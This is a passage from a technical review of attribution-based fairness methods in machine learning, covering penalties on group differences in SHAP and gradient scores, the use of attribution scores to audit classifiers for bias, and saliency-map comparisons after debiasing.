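A **group-difference penalty** covers every feature, including the proxies that penalties on identity words miss. It grows as the attributions for one group differ more from those for another. If a lender's model counted debt heavily against women and lightly against men, the penalty would be large even if the model approved both at the same rate.

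The aim is **procedural fairness**, which means judging similar people on the same grounds regardless of their group. Demographic parity and equalised odds concern only the results of decisions. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard trace procedural fairness to the philosopher John Rawls and to the psychologists John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who found in the 1970s that people judge institutions partly by how they reach decisions. People also accept an unfavourable decision more readily if they think the process was fair.

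In an early machine-learning version of this idea, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) asked people which features a model could fairly use. This approach tests a model's inputs, but not how the model uses them. *Fairness and Explainability* (Zhao, Wang and Derr, 2022) used attributions, but compared the quality of explanations across groups. Later methods compare the attributions themselves.

### Similar people or whole groups?

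"The same grounds" could mean that two similar people in different groups get similar attributions. It could also mean that the two groups' attributions have the same distribution, a condition with different consequences.

If attribution scores have the same joint distribution in both groups, the model satisfies demographic parity. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proves this for Shapley values. By completeness, each person's prediction is the average prediction plus the sum of their scores. If the joint distributions match, the sums have the same distribution in both groups, and so do the predictions.

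The proof depends on the scores of all the features. In one of Mougan and colleagues' examples, an input $x$ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, the protected attribute is $x^2$, and the model returns a multiple of $x$. Even conditional SHAP gives the protected attribute a score of zero for everyone, because $x$ averages zero in both groups. But if the model returned $x$ itself and a bank approved everyone with an output above 1.5, the bank would accept half of one group and nobody in the other.

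The converse of the theorem fails. Suppose a model adds up two features. One group averages −2 on the first and 2 on the second, the other group has the reverse, and the totals have the same distribution in both groups. Demographic parity holds although the attributions differ, which Mougan and colleagues count as unequal treatment. That is debatable, because if the features were coursework and exam marks, the model would add up everyone's marks in the same way, and one group would have done better in coursework and the other in exams.

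Making attributions alike for similar people does not guarantee parity. At the earlier bank that decides by postcode alone, two people with the same postcode get identical attributions whatever their groups. The process fully meets this standard of fairness, but the approval gap is still 70 percentage points. A penalty that compares similar people therefore acts mainly on direct use of the protected feature, while one that compares whole groups also acts on proxies and on any legitimate predictor that differs between groups.

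### Pairing people across groups

Ziming Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, compare similar people. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who penalised identity words.) For each person in the training data, they find the most similar person in the other group. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\|e_1^{(i)} - e_2^{(i)}\big\|_1$$

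where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is cross-entropy, $k$ is the number of pairs, and $e_1^{(i)}$ and $e_2^{(i)}$ are the attributions of the two people in pair $i$. In the main experiment $\alpha$ was 0.5 on every dataset.

They train with plain gradients for speed but evaluate the finished model with SHAP, using a test from *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Ziming Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). One run of the test took 85 seconds on average with SHAP, compared with a quarter of a second with gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. Running SHAP at each of 300 training iterations would add about seven hours to training that otherwise takes four seconds. With plain gradients, training took under nine seconds in total.

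The test uses 100 pairs of similar people to check whether the SHAP scores of the two sides could have come from the same distribution. Its result is a p-value, called the process score here. The team calls the process unfair if the score is below 0.05 and reads a score near 1 as a sign that the process is very fair. A p-value is an awkward measure of fairness because it depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the difference. With fewer pairs, the test missed some of the unfairness that it found with 100.

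Bad matches can also make a fair model look unfair. The German credit test set had only 200 people, and a model trained on features almost unrelated to sex scored 0.525 on it. Similar models scored at least 0.94 on the other eight datasets. The German score rose to 0.708 when the team could choose matches from all 1,000 people, and they recommend having at least that many.

Switching from SHAP to plain gradients can change the penalty substantially. If a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, its gradient is the same list of weights for everyone, so the penalty is zero even if nearly all the weight is on sex. If the output is a probability $p$ from a logistic model, the gradient is the weights multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.21 at both 0.3 and 0.7, so a pair with those two predictions would also add nothing to the loss. Ziming Wang and colleagues found that SHAP, gradient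 times input and Integrated Gradients gave nearly the same process scores on logistic regression, but they did not include the plain gradient in that comparison.

The penalty worked better on small neural networks than this argument suggests. SHAP scores for the protected attribute fell almost to zero on all seven datasets. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the gap between groups' positive prediction rates in percentage points.

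| Dataset (protected attribute) | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalty | Process score, ordinary | Process score, penalty | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 85.1% | 84.0% | 0.013 | 0.747 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| Bank, altered (marital status) | 86.2% | 83.0% | 0.002 | 0.993 | 15.0 | 6.9 |
| COMPAS (race) | 68.1% | 68.3% | 0.619 | 0.982 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
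| Default, altered (sex) | 79.7% | 79.5% | 0.000 | 0.938 | 12.6 | 5.8 |
| KDD, altered (sex) | 94.0% | 92.8% | 0.000 | 0.952 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| LSAT (race) | 89.9% | 89.5% | 0.422 | 0.808 | 20.1 | 6.3 |
| Synthetic | 88.6% | 87.2% | 0.049 | 1.000 | 33.6 | 22.2 |
| Mean | 84.4% | 83.5% | 0.158 | 0.917 | 19.1 | 12.2 |

The parity gap shrank on six of the seven datasets, and by about a third on average, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. But three of the datasets were easier than real data would be. Bank, Default and KDD originally had small gaps, so Ziming Wang and colleagues resampled positive examples from the advantaged group until the gap in the data exceeded 10 points. The resampling creates a link between group and label that the other features can't explain. A model can best use that link through the group column itself, and the penalty removes that kind of use. On the three unaltered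 real datasets, the gap fell a little on Adult, fell a lot on LSAT and grew on COMPAS.

A stronger penalty can narrow the gap further. The gap fell to 5.5 points on Adult with $\alpha$ at 3 and to 0.4 on LSAT with $\alpha$ at 2. The paper gives no accuracy for these settings, which we would need to interpret the smaller gaps, because a model that made the same prediction for everyone would have no gap at all.

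Deleting features may offer a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the penalty does. In the 2026 paper, Ziming Wang and colleagues deleted every feature whose SHAP scores differed significantly between the paired groups, then retrained the model. On Adult, the test always selected sex and "relationship", a column that includes the values "husband" and "wife". Across the six real datasets in the table, deletion lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points on average, compared with 1.0 for the penalty. It raised the process score to 1 or close to it on four of them, and demographic parity improved too. The comparison is rough because the starting models for COMPAS and LSAT differed slightly.

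There is also no control that pairs each person with the nearest person in the *same* group, which would show whether the comparison across groups matters. A penalty on differences between neighbours' gradients could well help by making the model smoother in general, a possibility the previous section raised for attribution penalties.

### A fair process with unequal results

On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records, a model can score well on one kind of fairness and poorly on the other. Raising the ordinary model's process score from 0.619 to 0.982 still left a parity gap of 26 points. Ziming Wang and colleagues also trained a model on only the three features least correlated with race. It had a perfect process score of 1.000 but a parity gap of 18.2 points. As in the postcode example, the model treats similar defendants alike, but its predictions differ between groups because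 the groups have different records.

Making predictions fairer also doesn't necessarily make attributions alike across groups. Ziming Wang and colleagues trained models for demographic parity with three established methods: a penalty on the gap between groups, a constraint on it, and an adversary that tries to guess the group from the predictions. All three reduced the gap substantially, but the process-fairness scores stayed near zero. On COMPAS and LSAT, where the process had been fairly even, it became unfair because, according to a SHAP analysis, the models now used the protected attribute to favour the disadvantaged group and offset the effect of the other features.

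They traced this trade-off with logistic regression by setting the weight on the protected attribute by hand. At a weight of zero, the process was fair but the results were unequal. As they moved the weight in favour of the disadvantaged group, the parity gap shrank and then grew again. In the earlier linear model $\hat{y} = x - 0.8a$, the weight of $-0.8$ on $a$ is the one that minimises this gap.

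These experiments cannot settle whether equal results matter more than equal grounds. Ziming Wang and colleagues suggest getting both by first removing information about the group from the data and then training with the penalty. When they did this, the parity gap was at most 5.3 points on the six real datasets. But the penalty probably contributed little. When they tried to make models unfair by *rewarding* attribution differences on the same cleaned data, they failed because the data contained no information about the group.

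Their next experiment provides their best evidence that attribution differences can cause unequal results. They added an invented group label to the cleaned data, assigned it by coin toss, and again rewarded attribution differences during training. The parity gap between the invented groups was 21 to 47 points. Because the groups differed only in this label, the model's use of it must have produced the gap. They conclude that an unfair process affects results more than biased data does. But the size of the effect depends on how strongly training rewarded the differences, and the experiment did not test gaps that arise through proxies.

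### One person and two baselines

A penalty can avoid imperfect matches by comparing each person with a copy that differs only in the protected attribute. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard describe one such penalty, EDiff, by Germino and colleagues, which penalises any difference in SHAP scores between the two. Across nine datasets and a range of preferences between utility, demographic parity and procedural fairness, EDiff gave the best trade-off 59% of the time. Its loss also includes a separate term for demographic parity, so this result can't be credited to the attribution term alone.

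Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, keep the person fixed and change the baseline input. Let $b_{y,g}$ be the average features of people in group $g$ whose true label is $y$. For a woman who repaid her loan, the program computes Integrated Gradients once from the average woman who repaid and once from the average man who repaid. It scales each list of attributions to length 1 and penalises the distance between them:

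$$V(x; y) \propto \left\| \frac{\mathrm{IG}(x; b_{y,0})}{\|\mathrm{IG}(x; b_{y,0})\|} - \frac{\mathrm{IG}(x; b_{y,1})}{\|\mathrm{IG}(x; b_{y,1})\|} \right\|_2$$

The full method, FairX, adds this term and a separate penalty on unequal results to the ordinary loss. It takes gradients of the score before the score is converted to a probability, which reduces the problem of saturation.

A linear model without the rescaling shows what the penalty discourages. If $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + c$, the attribution of feature $j$ from group $g$'s baseline is $w_j(x_j - b_{y,g,j})$. Subtracting one group's version from the other's eliminates $x_j$, and the squared distance is

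$$\sum_j w_j^2\,(b_{y,1,j} - b_{y,0,j})^2$$

The loss no longer depends on the person. It penalizes the weight of every feature whose average differs between groups among people with the same outcome. The penalty applies to the group column, whose averages are 0 and 1, and to proxies, but also to legitimate predictors. Suppose length of credit history predicts repayment equally well among men and women, but men who repay have longer histories on average than women who repay. The loss still penalizes the weight on credit history.

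In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard say that the formula identifies reliance on group differences "without legitimate predictive justification". The credit history example shows that conditioning on the outcome doesn't establish this lack of justification. A better argument for the penalty is that it can bring a linear model closer to equalised odds. The plain sum of the terms $w_j(b_{y,1,j} - b_{y,0,j})$ is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, so if every term is zero, that difference is zero too. The penalty therefore makes more sense as a constraint on results than as a test of whether the model's reliance on group differences is legitimate.

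Rescaling stops a model from lowering the loss by shrinking all its weights, which wouldn't change how it ranks anyone. But it also allows a model that uses only the postcode to have zero loss, however large the approval gap. Each of that model's lists of attributions has one nonzero entry. A person with the favoured postcode is above both groups' averages, so this entry becomes 1 in both lists after rescaling. For everyone else, it becomes −1 in both. A model with many features would rarely reach zero loss this way.

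Popoola and Sheppard tested FairX on four datasets. In the table, the error-rate gap is the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates, so zero means equalised odds.

| Dataset | Attribution disparity, ordinary | Attribution disparity, FairX | Error-rate gap, ordinary | Error-rate gap, FairX | F1, ordinary | F1, FairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.190 | 0.066 | 0.333 | 0.120 | 0.830 | 0.833 |
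| COMPAS | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Adult | 0.191 | 0.054 | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.669 | 0.676 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.538 | 0.534 |

The attributions became much more alike on every dataset, with almost no loss in F1. The error-rate gap barely changed on Adult and did not change on COMPAS. A larger reduction was possible on Adult, where an older method that constrains error rates directly cut the gap to 0.061, although F1 fell to 0.627. The only large improvement was on German Credit, but that dataset has just 1,000 people, the gap varied by about 0.1 between test folds, and FairX also penalises unequal results directly.

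An ablation on COMPAS was meant to separate the effects of the two penalties, but the error-rate gap was 0.017 with neither penalty, with either one alone and with both. The attribution penalty alone reduced the measure it targets by only 6%, and the two together reduced it by 24%.

COMPAS was a poor choice for this test because a model that is nearly always right has little room for unequal errors. The model's AUC was 0.98, whereas Ziming Wang and colleagues reached an accuracy of only 68% on a version of the dataset with the same number of people. One of the inputs in Popoola and Sheppard's version probably comes close to revealing the outcome. The paper also does not explain why the ordinary model's attribution disparity was 0.030 in the ablation but 0.193 in the main experiment.

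Across all 140 models in the main comparison, the correlation between attribution disparity and the error-rate gap was 0.24. Within single datasets it ranged from −0.12 on COMPAS to 0.38 on German Credit. The similarity of a model's attributions across groups is therefore a poor predictor of how equal its error rates are. Popoola and Sheppard take this as a reason to constrain both. It is also a reason for someone who cares mainly about equal errors not to expect much from the attribution penalty.

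### Differences that cancel out

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, make the strongest case that attributions contain something a penalty on results would miss. They work with medical images. A network converts each image into a list of internal features $z_1, \dots, z_D$, and its last layer combines them into a score:

$$s = b + \sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k z_k$$

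The attribution of feature $k$ is $\phi_k = w_k z_k$, which is gradient times input applied to the last layer. Take the average score of patients in group $a$ with true outcome $y$, and subtract the average for all patients with that outcome. The constant $b$ disappears, and since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

$$\Delta^{\text{out}}_{a,y} = \sum_{k=1}^{D} \Delta^{\phi}_{a,y,k}$$

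Here $\Delta^{\phi}_{a,y,k}$ is the corresponding difference in the average attribution of feature $k$. The gap in scores exactly equals the signed sum of these differences.

Signed differences can cancel. Suppose that there are two features, with differences of +0.30 and −0.28. The gap in scores is 0.02, but the absolute differences add up to 0.58. Özbulak and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio, $1 - 0.02/0.58 \approx 0.97$, meaning that cancellation hides 97% of the disparity. A penalty on the gap has almost nothing left to correct, so they add a second penalty on the absolute differences:

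$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} + \lambda_{\text{out}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \lambda_{\text{attr}}\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}}{D}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is binary cross-entropy. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ averages the absolute gaps in scores over groups and outcomes, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$ does the same for the summed absolute attribution differences.

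Gradient times input satisfies the identity exactly only because the last layer is linear. A method that is complete for any model, such as Integrated Gradients with a single shared baseline, would also satisfy it for a nonlinear model.

One reason to mind the cancellation, even when the gap is small, is that it may not hold at another hospital. If the first difference there were 0.20 instead of 0.30, the gap would go from +0.02 to −0.08. A model without any differences does not rely on cancellation to keep its gap small. Özbulak and colleagues did not test their models at other hospitals, so this remains a conjecture.

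A more awkward problem is that the amount of cancellation depends on how the network arranges its features. If both weights in the example are 1, the network could replace the two features with their sum, weighted 1, and their difference, weighted 0. Every patient would get the same score as before, but the attribution disparity would drop from 0.58 to 0.02 and the cancellation would disappear. A network could therefore lower the penalty partly by rearranging its internal features, without treating anyone differently. This problem is specific to internal features, because columns such as income and debt have a fixed meaning.

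The experiments covered telling malignant from benign skin lesions, with gender as the protected attribute, and detecting glaucoma from retinal images, with race as the protected attribute. Özbulak and colleagues trained 960 models using three existing penalties on unequal results (MeanEodd, Fairret and DiffEodd), with and without the attribution penalty added. The table gives the equalised odds difference and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), both in percent.

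| Task and existing penalty | Equalised odds difference, alone | Equalised odds difference, with attribution penalty | Balanced accuracy, alone | Balanced accuracy, with attribution penalty | Cancellation ratio, alone | Cancellation ratio, with attribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, MeanEodd | 5.52 | 4.20 | 82.34 | 82.20 | 0.735 | 0.347 |
| Skin, Fairret | 5.90 | 3.79 | 82.40 | 82.00 | 0.631 | 0.446 |
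| Skin, DiffEodd | 5.99 | 3.67 | 82.05 | 82.09 | 0.775 | 0.440 |
| Glaucoma, MeanEodd | 8.30 | 6.09 | 77.13 | 77.51 | 0.732 | 0.460 |
| Glaucoma, Fairret | 8.34 | 7.17 | 78.02 | 78.32 | 0.680 | 0.291 |
| Glaucoma, DiffEodd | 7.20 | 6.55 | 77.36 | 77.58 | 0.825 | 0.438 |

The equalised odds difference was 9.0% to 38.7% lower with the attribution penalty, and balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.40 points. Unlike FairX on Adult and COMPAS, the method improved both the attributions and the fairness of the predictions in all six comparisons. Rearranging features alone could not explain the fairer predictions, because it would leave every prediction unchanged.

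The comparison has a serious flaw, though. Özbulak and colleagues tried five strengths of each existing penalty. When they added the attribution penalty, they tried five strengths of it with each of those five, for 25 combinations. They used the test data to pick the setting and decision threshold with the smallest equalised odds difference, among those with nearly the best balanced accuracy. The combined method had five times as many chances to get a low figure by luck. If the settings differed only by chance, and independently, the best of 25 would typically be about 0.8 standard deviations lower than the best of 5.

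A second analysis fixes the threshold at 0.5 and scores each method on the range of trade-offs it offers between balanced accuracy and equalised odds, rather than on a single setting. The combined penalties scored 1.5% to 10.6% better, and all six confidence intervals excluded zero. But on this measure a method also scores better if it has more settings, because an extra model can extend the range but never shrink it. Resampling the test images doesn't remove this advantage, since each resample still compares 25 settings with 5.

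Luck may explain part of the improvement, because the reductions tended to be larger on the task where the method of choosing settings left more room for lucky choices. For skin lesions, the researchers chose the best setting separately in each of five folds, and the reductions were 24% to 39%. For glaucoma, they chose one setting by its average over five training runs, and the reductions were 9% to 27%. This is only suggestive, since the tasks also differ in other ways. Training each existing penalty at 25 settings, and choosing among them on separate validation images, would show how much of the improvement comes from the attributions.

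## Can attribution scores show whether a trained model is fair?

An auditor might compare attribution scores within one trained model to flag individual predictions that depend on a person's group, or compare scores across several models to decide which is fairest. Wang and colleagues, the team that penalised attributions to identity words, tested both uses on toxicity classifiers. The scores were fairly good at flagging predictions but unreliable for choosing between models.

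### Flagging predictions within one model

Wang and colleagues computed the individual unfairness for each comment and scored its identity words with 16 versions of the attribution methods. If a comment had several identity words, they kept the score with the largest absolute value. They then correlated the scores with individual unfairness, separately for each combination of group and predicted class, and averaged the absolute values of the correlations.

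The table gives results for race on Civil Comments. Qwen3-4B is one of the study's prompted language models.

| Score on the identity words | Correlation with individual unfairness, BERT | Correlation with individual unfairness, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
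| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not tested |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The averages use absolute values, so even random scores would average about 0.025 if each correlation covered 1,000 comments. KernelSHAP therefore did no better than chance on Qwen3-4B. The best score explains roughly two-fifths of the variation in individual unfairness on BERT, but only a tenth on Qwen3-4B.

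Occlusion has a built-in advantage here because it measures nearly the same thing as individual unfairness. Occlusion is the change in output when a mask replaces the identity word, and individual unfairness is the change when another group's word replaces it. When there are only two groups, both take about the same amount of computation. An auditor who can swap the words therefore has little reason to use occlusion instead.

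The L2 norms did much better than the means, which let positive and negative numbers in a word's embedding cancel. Wang and colleagues think the means fail because they depend on getting the direction of a word's effect right. Occlusion also has a direction, but gets it by running the model. The mean of Integrated Gradients is, apart from a constant factor, the sum that Liu and Avci penalised. This mean detected unfair predictions reasonably well on BERT and barely at all on Qwen3-4B.

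Occlusion and the L2 norms also worked well on Jigsaw comments and tweet sentiment. For gender, scoring only five pronouns worked almost as well as scoring the full word list. Correlations were lower mainly in models with little unfairness left, such as those trained with counterfactual data augmentation.

### Do more faithful scores detect more bias?

Wang and colleagues compared these correlations with the masking test described earlier, which measures how far a prediction falls when the highest-scoring words are masked. They found no clear link. Calculated from their figures, the rank correlation between the two results across 15 scores is −0.04 on BERT, which supports their finding, but 0.57 on Qwen3-4B, which suggests a moderate link. However, many of the scores are variants of one another, so there are effectively fewer than 15 independent scores.

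They give two reasons why the tests can disagree. The masking test depends on the scores of all the words in a comment, while detection depends only on the identity words. The masking test also deletes words, whereas individual unfairness is measured by swapping them.

A third reason is that methods do better on the masking test when their scores distinguish words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. If a method ranks words by the absolute value of their scores, some of the top-ranked words oppose the prediction, and masking them makes the model more confident. On BERT, taking absolute values cut occlusion's result on the masking test from 13.2 to 0.8 but slightly improved its ability to detect unfair predictions.

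Faithfulness benchmarks are therefore a risky way to choose a score for checking fairness. On BERT, the masking test would select DecompX over attention, although attention detected unfair predictions much better. A better test would target the protected feature directly, by swapping the identity words in a sample of comments and checking which score best predicts the changes in the model's output. This also tests faithfulness, but only to how the model responds to the protected feature.

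### Language models and people as judges

Another way to audit predictions is to ask a language model whether they look biased. Wang and colleagues tried this with about 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments about race. The judges were Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. In one version, the researchers asked the judge whether the prediction relied on stereotypes. In the other, they asked it to list the five words that had influenced the prediction most, and flagged the prediction if the list contained an identity word. For comparison, they flagged the half of the predictions with the highest gradient norms on the identity words.

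The last column of this table is calculated from their averages and gives the share of all individual unfairness that fell on flagged predictions.

| Method | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, others | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 17% |
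| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 70% |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 98% |

When asked directly, Qwen3-4B flagged few predictions, and those it flagged were fairer than average. Asking for a list of words worked better, but it still caught much less unfairness than the gradient did with about the same number of flags. Asking for ten words gave worse results than asking for five. Both judges are weak by current standards, so a newer model might do better. But a judge given only a comment and a label has no direct information about how the classifier works, while the gradient is computed from the classifier's weights.

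The gradient's 98% may partly reflect the model's confidence rather than its use of identity words. Suppose that swapping the identity word always raises the model's internal score by 0.5. A probability of 0.5 then becomes 0.62, but a probability of 0.99 only becomes 0.994. Gradients of the probability shrink in the same way when the model is confident, so a gradient on *any* word, even "the", might flag many of the same comments. Flagging the predictions that the model is least sure of would be an easy control that needs no attributions. This doesn't explain the success of attention on BERT, because attention weights don't automatically shrink when a prediction is confident.

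People can also use the scores to judge a model's bias. Six annotators looked at attributions for 48 comments and rated from 1 to 5 how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 when they saw absolute occlusion scores, 0.40 with attention and 0.34 with ordinary occlusion. They found the L2 norm of gradient times input the easiest to interpret, but the correlation was only 0.12 when they used it. With only 48 comments, the differences between the top three correlations mean little.

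### Choosing the fairest model

To test comparisons between models, Wang and colleagues used seven versions each of BERT and RoBERTa (one ordinary and six debiased with established methods) and four prompts for each of the larger language models. They ranked the candidates by the average absolute attribution score on identity words in 200 to 500 held-out comments, then checked this ranking against individual unfairness on the test comments. The alternative was to measure individual unfairness directly on the held-out comments.

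No score consistently matched direct measurement. Some did well in some cases, such as the gradient's L2 norm for race and religion in BERT, and occlusion for gender and religion in Qwen3-4B. But direct measurement was always best at identifying the fairest candidate, and it ranked the four prompts perfectly. A random ranking of four prompts is perfect one time in 24, so a score's occasional success is weak evidence. Attributions also often took longer to compute than the swaps.

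The researchers also tried to predict gaps in accuracy and error rates from differences between the groups' average attribution scores. These predictions were no better than chance, but neither were predictions based on the held-out gaps themselves, so the failure may have little to do with attributions.

Their explanation for the contrast with the first use is that debiasing changes a model's behaviour and therefore its attributions, so scores from before and after debiasing are no longer on the same scale. Suppose one model's scores are always a tenth of its individual unfairness and another's are always half. Within each model, the scores rank predictions perfectly by unfairness. But if the first model has an average unfairness of 3 and the second an average of 1, their average scores are 0.3 and 0.5, and the less fair model looks fairer.

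The prompt can also change the scale of the scores. The attention weights at each step add up to 1, so adding worked examples to a prompt may leave less attention for the identity words, even if those words affect the output just as much.

Even retraining a model can change its scores for reasons unrelated to fairness. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes attribution methods that systematically favour certain words or positions in a text, and argues that this preference can depend on the method, the type of model and the random seed. In one comparison, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text. Such a preference affects comments in similar ways within a single model, but when models are compared, it could easily be mistaken for a difference in how much they rely on identity words.

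Explanation quality and fairness may also vary independently. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023) found evidence of this by comparing RoBERTa models trained for fairness, for better explanations or for neither, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. However, it judged explanations by their agreement with human annotations, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

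### What happens after training on a score?

An attribution penalty lowers the scores on identity words by design, so those scores might stop being useful for finding remaining bias. Wang and colleagues checked this by repeating the detection test on BERT models they had debiased for race with different penalties.

Attention scores became much worse at detecting unfair predictions, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention. Integrated Gradients got worse when the penalty used gradients. Occlusion and the L2 norms of the gradient, gradient times input and DeepLift changed little, and some improved.

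Less unfairness remained in these models, which can lower any correlation with it. But all the scores for a given model were compared against the same remaining unfairness, so this can't easily explain why attention failed and occlusion did not. Perhaps the penalty pushed attention on identity words close to zero in every comment, leaving little variation to detect, while some information about those words still reached the output through the surrounding words.

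The *size* of a penalised score is even weaker evidence than its correlation with unfairness, because training directly penalises size. Wang and colleagues think the distinction between size and correlation explains why their conclusions differ from those of Dimanov and colleagues, who considered only the size of the attributions. Both could be right, because a penalised model's scores can be small enough to reassure an auditor and still be larger on the predictions that depend most on the person's group.

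A score that served as a training target is therefore a poor check on that training. The evidence is strongest for attention, and it comes from one type of bias in one model. Gradient norms remained useful after these penalties, so not every score is affected. But a developer can't know in advance which scores will remain useful, and using a check that works differently, such as occlusion after a penalty on attention, takes little extra work. Low scores are also weak evidence when the developer has an interest in passing the audit and could have trained the model to hide its use of the feature.

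### Saliency maps as evidence of bias removal

Researchers working on images often compare saliency maps from before and after debiasing. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) turned this comparison into a set of measurements. They trained a ResNet-50 network to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, and treated wearing a necktie, or in a second version a hat, as the protected attribute. The necktie is a proxy for gender, so their fairness results compare people with and without neckties rather than men and women.

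They removed photographs from the training data until neckties and smiles had a chosen correlation, from 0 to 0.8. After training the network, they debiased it on separate photographs with the same correlation and tested it on photographs without any. They then drew a rectangle $R$ around the place where a necktie usually appears. If $p_{ij}$ is the score of a pixel and $P$ is the whole image, two of their measures are

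$$\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in R} p_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)\in P} p_{ij}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(i,j)\in R}\big(p^{\text{before}}_{ij} - p^{\text{after}}_{ij}\big)$$

The first measure is the share of the total score that lies inside the rectangle, and the second is the average drop in the score there after debiasing. The third is the fraction of pixels in the rectangle whose score dropped, and the fourth is a test of whether the average drop is statistically significant. The maps came from Integrated Gradients and from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network while keeping the total constant. Both methods led to the same conclusions for neckties and hats.

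The debiasing methods had quite different effects on the maps:

- **Threshold adjustment**, a method from Hardt and colleagues that changes only the cut-off for a positive prediction, left the maps unchanged.
- **Adversarial fine-tuning**, in two versions, reduced the scores in the necktie area modestly but kept the general pattern of the maps. One version came closest to equalised odds of all the methods.
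- **Concept removal**, also in two versions, acts on the network's internal activations and has no fairness objective. It shifted the maps most and also brought the network closer to equalised odds, but it reduced accuracy.

Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that a network becomes fairer when its focus moves away from a protected attribute, and that its focus moves away when it becomes fairer. The concept-removal results support the first claim, since those methods targeted the necktie and fairness improved. The second claim is less well supported, because changing the cut-offs can equalise error rates without altering the network, and maps can't show such an improvement. The method with the fairest predictions also changed the averaged maps less than concept removal did, so the amount of change in a map is a poor way to rank debiasing methods.

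The measures also require the maps to be faithful and to have the same scale before and after debiasing. They therefore depend on comparing scores between models, which failed on text. In the planted-tag experiments described earlier, Integrated Gradients highlighted a hospital tag even in networks that did not rely on it. A debiased network might therefore no longer rely on a necktie that its map still highlights.

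Negative scores cause another problem. For smiling people with neckties, the original network's map had strongly negative scores in the necktie area, meaning the necktie counted against a smile. If debiasing changed a pixel's score from −0.3 to 0, the second formula would give −0.3, which would wrongly suggest that the network now relied more on the necktie. Using absolute values would avoid this.

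Comparisons between maps may be more likely to work when the networks differ only in their training pictures. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely GradCAM maps overlap with the object that a network should use. Its first test used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land. As the share of training pictures with a matching background rose from 50% to 100%, overlap with the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst-performing group fell from 0.81 to 0.21. Overlap therefore fell by 42% and accuracy by 74%, although the paper describes the two falls as almost exactly proportional. The maps still tracked the growing bias.

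The relationship mostly disappeared on CelebA, where the overlap between a map and the relevant part of the face did not correlate strongly with accuracy on the worst-performing group across 17 attributes. For example, the map for lipstick overlapped little with the mouth, although accuracy was moderately high.

Similar maps could also be misleading. The maps for eyeglasses and gender had a similarity of 0.86 out of 1, although the correlation between the two attributes was only 0.26. To find out why, Serianni and colleagues trained a gender classifier only on photographs of people wearing glasses. It focused on the mouth instead of the eyes, which suggests that the original classifiers had used different features in the same part of the face. The rectangle around a necktie can likewise contain a collar or a neckline, and a map does not show which of them the network is using.

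## How can a fairness constraint depend less on the attribution score?

A developer who distrusts attribution scores can penalise a more robust score, or train without scores and constrain the model's outputs, error rates or internal representation instead. Researchers have tried all of these approaches, but rarely on the same data.

### Penalising the steepest slope nearby

An ordinary gradient penalty uses the slope at a single point. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, object that two nearly identical inputs can have very different gradients, so training may flatten the slope at each example and leave it steep right beside it. Their method, R4, extends the penalty of Ross and colleagues to a region around each example:

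$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| < \varepsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|_2$$

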